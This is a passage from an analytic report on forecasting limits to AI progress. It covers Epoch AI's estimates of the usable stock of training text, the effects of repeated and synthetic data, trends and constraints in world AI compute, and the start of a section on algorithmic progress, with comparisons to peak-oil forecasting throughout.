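Common Crawl may also be an unrepresentative sample of the web. About 45 percent of its pages are in English, but one group that monitors languages online estimates the English share of the web at about 20 percent. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that correcting for this would multiply the total by at most 45/20, or 2.25. They also noticed that Google's index had not grown over the previous decade, even though the number of internet users had. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or Google may limit the size of its index. Google and Common Crawl may also both miss the web's growth outside the West, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

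For an upper bound, they estimated that the whole web contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text. They multiplied the number of internet users in each year by the amount of text each user writes per year, which they assumed to be constant, and added up the years.

They also separately estimated how much text is on closed platforms, which search engines mostly can't reach. They did this by estimating the amount of text on four platforms, one of them open, and dividing each figure by that platform's share of web traffic.

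| Platform | Text on the platform (trillion tokens) | Share of web traffic | Implied total (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 3.6% | 3,000 |
| Twitter | 17 | 1.3% | 1,370 |
| Instagram | 8 | 1.5% | 580 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.44% | 140 |

The implied totals differ by a factor of 21 because people write far more per visit on some platforms than on others. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean, 760 trillion, and warned that it was accurate only to within an order of magnitude. They left this text out of the main forecast because using it would violate users' privacy and because competing companies control it.

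Much public text is too low in quality to train on, but developers can use good text more than once. After adjusting for both, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The remaining step is to project how fast training sets will grow. Villalobos and colleagues combined the past trend, growth of about 2.4-fold a year, with a projection from computing power. For a fixed amount of computing, a model performs best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter (a number that training adjusts). The computing needed is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the ideal training set grows with the square root of computing power. If computing power quadruples every year, the training set should double every year.

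A simple calculation roughly reproduces the forecast. O'Brien (2024) reported in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens by mid-2024. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year from that size, they will reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in 3.4 years, in late 2027. With a stock of 100 trillion the date is 2026, and with 1,000 trillion it is 2029. The later part of Epoch's range, up to 2032, must therefore come mostly from the chance that training sets grow more slowly.

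Developers can also reach the limit sooner if they choose smaller models. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them, using more text per parameter than the rule recommends. Meta used about ten times the recommended ratio for the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of computing, multiplying the ratio by f multiplies the training set by √f. A ratio 100 times as high therefore requires 10 times as much text, and developers would use the whole stock 2.6 years sooner. This agrees with Epoch's projection that overtraining to this degree would use the whole stock by 2025.

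### Why the forecast moved by four years

The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was only about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. After looking at three existing training sets, they assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30 to 50 percent of any high-quality set, and scaled up to get the total. Hubbert had inferred the amount of natural gas in America from his oil estimate in a similar way.

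The amount of web text in this estimate depended on the recipe developers were using at the time, not on a measurement of how much good text the web contained. In 2023 other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than the curated sources, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. The added text already existed, just as the oil in shale existed before fracturing made it worth drilling.

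Other work from 2023 showed that models could learn from several passes through the same text, which added another factor of 2 to 5. Together, the two changes made the stock 10 to 25 times as large. (The published figure of 300 trillion is 30 times the old one, but all these numbers are rounded.)

At 2.4-fold growth, such an increase buys very little time:

ln(10)/ln(2.4) = 2.6 years

ln(25)/ln(2.4) = 3.7 years

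The table compares this with the delay for oil early in its production curve, when output grows by 7 percent a year.

| Increase in the stock | Delay for training text | Delay for oil |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 2.6 years | 33 years |
| 25 times | 3.7 years | 46 years |

The same increase delays the oil peak more than 12 times as long as it delays the full use of text. An error in the stock estimate therefore shifts a data forecast less than an oil forecast, at least while training sets keep growing so fast. An error in the growth rate shifts the data forecast much more. If training sets grew by only 50 percent a year from 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2031 instead of late 2027.

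Epoch's 2022 forecast was fairly accurate about how much text developers would use. Llama 3's training set passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the year Epoch had expected developers to run out of high-quality text. But the forecast greatly underestimated the stock of such text, so training sets kept growing past the estimated limit. Hubbert's larger estimate for American oil had also predicted the date of the peak well but put the stock too low.

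### Training sets in 2026

Several developers have published the sizes of their recent training sets, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects some of them. Xiaomi reports the figure for its own model, and the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online list of training sets, includes the figure for Trinity Large. The largest 2026 set in the table is from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes how the company built it.

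| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 2025 | 23 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 2026 | 17 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 2026 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

The largest token count in the table grew 2.4-fold in the year between Llama 3 and Qwen3, but it has not grown since. If the trend had continued, a developer would have trained a model on about 86 trillion tokens by 2026.

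DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 11 percent of Epoch's effective stock of 300 trillion. If training sets resumed growing 2.4-fold a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years, near the end of 2028. At 1.5-fold a year, closer to the average since Llama 3, they would take more than five years. Both dates fall within Epoch's range, so the published figures don't yet contradict its forecast.

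However, the 11 percent figure understates how close the limit is, because the 300 trillion tokens include the gain from repeating text in training. Without repetition, the stock of good text is 60 to 150 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's training set is between a fifth and a half of that size. Some of that set may not be human text, so the share of the stock it uses could be lower.

The table also omits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the strongest models but do not publish the sizes of their recent training sets. Epoch left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of its 2024 analysis for the same reason. These gaps are unlikely to be random, since the companies that withhold their figures have some of the largest budgets. If one of them has already used 100 trillion tokens, full use at trend growth would come about 15 months earlier.

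Even the published sizes aren't strictly comparable, because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, lists a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens, counted by that model's own method. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens by any of the other methods the report compares. A change in how tokens are counted can therefore look like growth in the data, just as including natural gas liquids in crude oil figures can look like growth in oil production.

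### Using the same text again

Epoch's estimate depends heavily on how much a model learns from text it has already seen. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as training on new text. Later passes helped less, with little gain after about the sixteenth and none after about the fortieth.

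A simple model assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before. If a dataset has n tokens, any number of passes is worth at most

n(1 + δ + δ² + ...) = n/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.8, for example, unlimited repetition is worth no more than five times the original text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a similar limit. But experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) suggest that the simple model overestimates the value of repetition. After too many repetitions, the trained models' errors on new text began to increase instead of levelling off.

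Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect more directly. They trained models of several sizes on repeated text and compared each one with a model of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after R passes, where

R ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

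At the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, R is between five and six. The first pass counts in full and each later pass counts half, so the dataset's effective size is about three times its actual size. At 300 tokens per parameter, R is about ten and the effective size is about five and a half times the actual size. Both results are close to the factor of 2 to 5 that Epoch used.

Repetition can also do harm. In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, the repeated run ended up worse than a single pass through the same text. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

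Applying these results to the largest AI models is another extrapolation from partial data. The formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Chai and Xiong found that R hardly depended on model size if the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same. This is encouraging, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model thousands of times larger.

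Repetition seems to work better at a later stage of training, when developers use worked examples to teach a model to reason. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that several passes through a small set of examples can beat one pass through a larger set.

### Synthetic text, practice and closed websites

Developers can also have a model write the training text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought that such synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Developers now use it much more widely. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, the makers of Trinity Large's dataset generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in various languages and 0.8 trillion of code. If they used all these tokens once, nearly half of Trinity Large's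 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic.

This shows that developers find synthetic text useful, but not how much human text it can replace. When a model rewrites a web page, the result may add little new information, so it could be closer to a repeated page than to a new one. The tracker also lists Monad, which was trained entirely on synthetic text but has only 56 million parameters.

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told O'Brien that training on a model's output is like photocopying a photocopy, because some information disappears each time. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *model collapse*. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and template-based pages out of its web data to reduce this risk. As such pages fill more of the web, a count of all its text will increasingly overstate how much people wrote.

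Models can also learn by practice. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate models this way for mathematics, programming and other fields, then combining their skills in a single model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes generating many examples of tasks that require tools, and letting the model practise in real and simulated environments.

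Epoch's stock of public text includes none of this practice, so the forecast omits a source of training data, much as a forecast based only on a region's own oil omits imports. Practice is easiest to expand where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program, and harder in history or literary translation, where checking usually takes a person with the right knowledge. Both companies also trained their models on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before the practice began.

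Website owners can shrink the usable stock by refusing access. O'Brien reported in 2024 that some owners were trying to keep AI companies out, often after the companies had copied their text, while Reddit and several news organisations were selling access. Wikipedia imposed few restrictions. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, losing half of the stock would bring full use forward by only about ten months. This figure may understate the effect, because the owners with the best text have the strongest reason to charge for it. The loss would also hurt a new company more than one that already holds copies.

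### "Peak data" and the comparison with oil

In a December 2024 conference talk, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared data to a fossil fuel. He said that AI had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet, and that the usual way of training models on ever more text would end. He expected developers to turn to alternatives such as synthetic data.

This was premature as a claim about the size of training sets. DeepSeek V3, released the same month, used 14.8 trillion tokens, and its successor used more than twice as many. Sutskever was more accurate about the alternatives, since synthetic text and reinforcement learning have become a large part of training and AI systems have kept improving.

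Ferguson and Levin (2024) had already set out the main objection to such forecasts that August, in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* They accepted that companies were running out of cheap data, but argued that scarcity would make more expensive sources worthwhile, as high oil prices had done for deep wells and shale. They pointed to private company records, undigitised archives and things nobody records yet, such as surgeons' hand movements. OpenAI had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on data licences.

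Developers have turned to more kinds of data. DeepSeek made a special effort to collect scientific papers and technical reports for its latest models, and it also collected more text in other languages. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Moonshot AI continued training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text.

The size of the untapped sources overstates how much they could add to the supply of training text. Ferguson and Levin cite estimates that search engines can't reach 96 to 99.8 percent of online data, but much of this is private, repetitive or not text. In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate that smartphones produced 33 exabytes (33 billion gigabytes) of data in five years, assuming an average of one gigabyte per device. They did not measure how much of it would help a language model. Even if developers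 could find 100 times as much good text, it would last only 5.3 more years at 2.4-fold annual growth. More expensive sources can support AI progress for much longer only if developers need less new text each year.

Prices could help show whether text is scarce, as they do for oil. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading AI companies spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. A sharp rise in what companies pay for text relative to chips would therefore be better evidence of scarcity than the size of a training set.

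The comparison with oil also fails for the more basic reason that any number of companies can train on the same text without using it up. About 70 percent of the training data for Motif 3 came from Nemotron, an existing collection that remains available to everyone else. Text is unlike a mined deposit in this respect, although Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch's forecast, told O'Brien that the race for it was like a "literal gold rush" that depletes a natural resource.

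Hubbert's argument that output must eventually return to zero doesn't apply to text. Once a training set includes all the usable text, the next one can include it again, along with whatever people have written since. In 2022, Epoch expected the stock of high-quality text to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year. If nothing else changed, annual growth in the use of human text would slow from 2.4-fold to about 4 to 5 percent, but use would never decline.

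Models could also keep improving for a while after that. A standard formula for the error that remains after training is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If D stops growing, developers can still reduce the middle term by making the model larger. But the error can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could add as much improvement as a 100-fold increase in computing power would bring if text were unlimited. Computing power that grows fourfold a year takes 3.3 years to increase that much. After that, progress would depend on other kinds of data or on learning more from the same text.

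## Forecasting a peak in AI compute

Developers need more computing power, or *compute*, to keep making models larger. The world's supply has been growing several-fold a year, and forecasters have begun to ask when that growth will slow or stop. Most of their evidence covers only part of the industry, such as one company's models, the data centres that researchers have found, or the American power grid.

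### What could peak

"Peak compute" could refer to the largest training run, one company's capacity, the new capacity that chipmakers sell each year, or the total capacity they have sold to date. The table gives a recent figure for each, mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The unit of capacity is the H100 equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents.

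| Quantity | Recent size | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | About 5 × 10^26 operations | About 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| OpenAI's capacity | 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 4-fold a year |
| New capacity sold per year | About 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025 | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Total capacity sold to date | About 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 3-fold in 2025 |

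(The 13 million is inferred from the total, which roughly tripled during 2025.)

Hubbert's method doesn't work for AI compute. Companies manufacture chips, so there is no fixed stock to estimate and no halfway point at which output should peak. Buyers also retire old chips, so the capacity in use depends only on what they bought in recent years.

Sales and capacity in use can peak years apart. Suppose chips last five years, and sales grow 2.5-fold a year until they peak, then fall by 20 percent a year. In the table, sales in the peak year equal 1.

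| Years after sales peak | New capacity that year | Total in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.69 |

The total in use doubles after sales have peaked and reaches its own maximum four years later.

Better chips also make a peak less likely. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30 percent more AI compute each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a yearly gain of 38 percent in the performance of a typical AI chip, and finds a gain of 34 percent in performance per watt at the leading sites. So if companies spent the same amount every year, bought the same number of chips or added the same amount of power, new capacity would still grow by about a third a year. For it to fall, one of these inputs would have to shrink by roughly a quarter a year. A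 ceiling on the supply of chips or power would therefore only slow growth, while a peak would require a fall in supply or a sharp cut in investment, perhaps because customers wanted less AI than companies had expected.

### A smaller training run at OpenAI

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

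Epoch AI had a different explanation. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text, as on post-training, which later teaches it to reason and follow instructions. New post-training methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

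OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data, and its competitors were gaining on it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model to save time.

The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for all research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, though both figures are uncertain. Even if GPT-4.5's final run cost $500 million, the top of the range Epoch AI suggests, that would be about a tenth of the 2024 total. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later, and its computing capacity roughly quadrupled.

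In one year, OpenAI's final training run shrank while its compute capacity grew fourfold and the world's grew threefold. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so even a fall in its total use would have been weak evidence of a world peak.

It is also unclear which compute to count toward a training run. Developers sometimes use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If so, the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 might be smaller than it looks, or there might be no drop.

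Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but no outside estimate of training compute appears to be public for it or any other closed frontier model of 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be about nine times as large. The list would look the same whether compute had plateaued or companies had not disclosed larger runs, so anyone who plotted it could easily conclude that compute peaked in 2025.

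### The data centres that researchers can see

Pilz and colleagues studied hardware instead of models. They searched news reports, company announcements and existing lists for AI supercomputers, and found about 500 that had opened or been announced between 2019 and early 2025. They included only systems on a single campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's top ten when they opened, and extended those trends from xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025.

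| | Yearly growth, 2019 to 2025 | Leader in March 2025 | Extrapolation to June 2027 | Extrapolation to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (H100 equivalents) | 2.5-fold | 200,000 | 1 million | 20 million |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 9 gigawatts |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $25 billion | $200 billion |

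So far the extrapolation has been slightly too low. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 2, now the largest site by compute, at 1.11 million H100 equivalents. The largest site by power is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing equipment draws 1.04 gigawatts before cooling. By late 2026, both had reached the level extrapolated for June 2027.

The record for a single site may stop rising for a while. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. He expected no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the trend would resume. If he is right, a forecaster who follows only the largest site will see a plateau caused by construction schedules.

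The sample is much less reliable as a guide to total capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and coverage varies greatly between companies. The sample includes 43 percent of Meta's capacity, 20 percent of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. It also includes at least a fifth of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's own chips (TPUs), although Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Governments tend to publish more about their systems than companies do, and the leading government and university systems grew only 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company systems. A total based on published systems would therefore tend to grow more slowly than the true total.

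The sample wasn't representative by company or chip, but its country shares roughly match another estimate. In March 2025, about 75 percent of the sample's performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The two estimates cover different periods and use different sources, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the sample was representative by country.

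According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its newer database covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026. Coverage has roughly tripled since the older dataset, so joining the two into one series would create false growth. The latest months can instead look too low. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers find sites through news, company announcements, social media and satellite images, so they may miss a new site for some time.

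The unseen-share test, used earlier for fish catches, can show how much the missing 56 percent matters. If capacity at the tracked sites is multiplied by a in a year, and capacity elsewhere by b, the world total becomes

0.44a + 0.56b

The total falls only if this sum is below 1.

| Capacity at tracked sites over a year | Change elsewhere needed for the world total to fall |
|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold | Impossible, even if every other site closed |
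| Grows by 50 percent | A fall of more than 39 percent |
| Stays the same | Any fall |
| Falls by 20 percent | Growth of less than 16 percent |

While capacity at the tracked sites is more than doubling every year, the missing data can't hide a world peak. A future decline at those sites would be much harder to interpret, because growth of 16 percent elsewhere would cancel a 20 percent fall at every tracked site. That growth would be a modest assumption, since world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

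### Texas and the American grid

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main limit on AI supercomputers. Their trend implies a need for 9 gigawatts in 2030, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any industrial site had ever needed. But the limit applies to a single campus. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several sites, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, so a developer that can't get 9 gigawatts in one place may be able to use smaller amounts in several.

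Political limits are also local. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's grid. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing its first group study of large power users. ERCOT also stopped approving the start-up of data centres that use 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, but by November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

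Texas has 14 of the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. If it also had that share of world capacity, about 15 percent, and its sites stopped growing while capacity elsewhere grew 2.5-fold, world capacity would still grow 2.3-fold. The state's pause on data centre approvals also doesn't stop all growth there. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the pause could delay about 300 large data centres but that it didn't cover many other projects.

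Some developers avoid the grid. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, found that the projects still going ahead in Texas tended to have their own power and a customer. Chevron, for example, is building a power plant to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. Other developers can build abroad. The fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's list is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that limits on land, energy and building time would push training sites towards countries with less regulation, such as those in the Middle East.

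In the terms used earlier for oil and coal, a state or country has an open boundary, because companies inside it can use computers elsewhere. The boundary isn't fully open, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and a company that has already secured a site, permits and transformers may lose months or years by moving its project. Companies can build a large data centre in less than two years, so the Texas pause could still reduce the capacity that opens in 2027 or 2028.

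The queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid is a poor measure of future demand. By August, ERCOT had more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand its grid had ever met. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September, ERCOT gave 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, conditional places in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from the first study. Removing speculative projects from the queue could look like a collapse in construction even if nobody cancelled a building.

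### A few large buyers

Spending plans might seem a better guide to the world total, because a few companies do most of the buying. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The big American technology companies, led by the first four, have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that their plans for the year implied similar growth.

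By comparison, all the advanced economies account for only about 45 percent of world oil demand. If the five cut their capacity by 20 percent, everyone else would have to increase theirs by 49 percent in the same year to keep the total level. This calculation uses the five's share of existing capacity, which may differ from their share of new purchases. Still, a lasting fall in their spending would be strong evidence of a world peak in chip sales.

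China could offset only part of such a fall. Its share of world compute is small, and it can't freely buy the best American chips or the machines needed to make its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Official records miss some of China's purchases. Trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into the country through Malaysia, but even several times that amount would be small beside world spending on AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI expected to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026.

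A more serious gap is spending that moves off the large companies' books. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. This purchase wouldn't appear in the five large companies' total capital spending, even though Google designed the chips. If such deals become common, reported spending by the five could peak while world spending continues to grow.

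### Limits that every buyer shares

A shortage of advanced chips, memory or finance is harder to escape than a shortage of power in Texas. A company can move its data centre to Malaysia, but it will still need chips from the same few factories. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google. Buyers everywhere draw on the same worldwide supplies, so a shortage reported by one large buyer is stronger evidence about the others than a local power shortage would be.

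Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that output of AI chips could grow 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year until 2030. This gives 7 to 144 million chips in 2030, a wide range partly because estimates of output in 2024 already differed by a factor of two. If new chips also become 38 percent faster every year, the new capacity sold would grow 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Recent growth of 2.5-fold is near the top of that range. If chip output grows at the low end, growth in sales of new capacity will have to slow even if the power and money are available.

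One chipmaker's sales are still an unreliable guide to total AI compute. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its next generation of chips, so its sales could dip between generations. But from the second to the third quarter of 2026, the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents. A forecaster who followed only Nvidia would have missed that growth.

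Nearly every AI chip needs a fast and expensive kind of memory, so memory is a shared limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. A memory shortage would raise costs for both Nvidia's customers and Google, so buyers would save little by switching chips.

Prices suggest that demand was growing faster than supply in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) described stricter usage limits and more frequent outages at Anthropic, and quoted a cloud executive who said that all the power available through 2026 was already taken. The executive sells computing capacity and benefits when customers expect scarcity, but the rise in rental prices supports the claim. If weak demand were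 about to cause a peak, prices should have been falling.

Forecasters disagree more about finance. An article by The Information on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. These cloud companies are much smaller than Amazon or Google and depend heavily on outside money, so they would notice a shortage of capital first.

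Epoch AI's study of Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in infrastructure. Lenders have since provided or promised nearly that much. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip financing if Anthropic stopped paying, but investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection. They charged 8.5 percent interest on the unprotected debt, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

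This is good evidence that lenders were willing to take large risks in early 2026, but Anthropic is an unusual borrower. Its annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May, so the deal doesn't show that a slower-growing company could borrow on the same terms. Broadcom and Google also guarantee many of the payments in these deals. A default by one large developer could make both companies more cautious and frighten lenders everywhere, which a grid pause in one state could not do.

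In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. If investors refused to lend or buy shares, spending would probably level off, but better chips would still let new capacity grow by about 30 percent a year.

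### Forecasts of slower growth

Most researchers who foresee a limit expect compute to grow more slowly, not to peak, and some of the slowdown has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that the new capacity added each quarter grew roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect only the gap between Nvidia's chip generations.

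Epoch AI's main forecast, from May 2026, concerns the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world by taking a larger share of its compute, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. If they have a share s of the total and their capacity grows g-fold a year while the world's grows w-fold, then

years until they use everything = ln(1/s) / ln(g/w)

In Epoch AI's example, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year, while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years, reaches about 80 percent in five, and would reach 100 percent after 5.6. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the later data suggest, they would reach 100 percent after 3.4 years, near the end of 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, because other users also need compute.

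To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. Epoch AI starts from spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling that each year gives $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8 percent of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because the stock of chips could keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

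The forecast depends on two growth rates estimated from only two or three years of data. Anthropic's revenue figures are a reason to doubt that a slowdown is close, because a company whose revenue grows fivefold in five months can pay for much more compute than a trend in capital spending would suggest. But chip factories take years to build, so more revenue might only raise prices at first.

Growth in training compute could also slow when developers stop lengthening their training runs. According to Pilz and colleagues, the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, partly because runs became 1.4 times as long each year. If this continued, a run in 2030 would last about 16 months, longer than one estimate of the optimal length. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow only 3-fold a year unless the power of developers' computers starts to grow faster.

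Developers could delay that slowdown. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Using an entire supercomputer for one run would allow about 1.4 years of growth at the usual rate of fivefold per year, but companies would have to give up experiments or customer services.

Counting operations can also make a slowdown look worse than it is for customers. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when world capacity, measured in operations per second, grew 2.6-fold. Running a trained model depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, and both improved faster than the number of operations per second.

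## Forecasting a slowdown in algorithmic progress

Developers can also improve a model without using more compute, by finding better ways to train it. Researchers measure this *algorithmic progress* by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. If reaching a given test score took 9 units of compute last year and takes 3 this year, progress was 3x a year. Most estimates also include the effect of better training data.

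Nobody knows how many better methods researchers could still find, so there is no stock to estimate. A peak can only mean that the yearly rate of improvement stops rising and then falls. If it fell from 3x to 2x, for example, efficiency would still double every year. Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so if training compute grew fivefold a year, combined growth would drop from 15-fold to tenfold.

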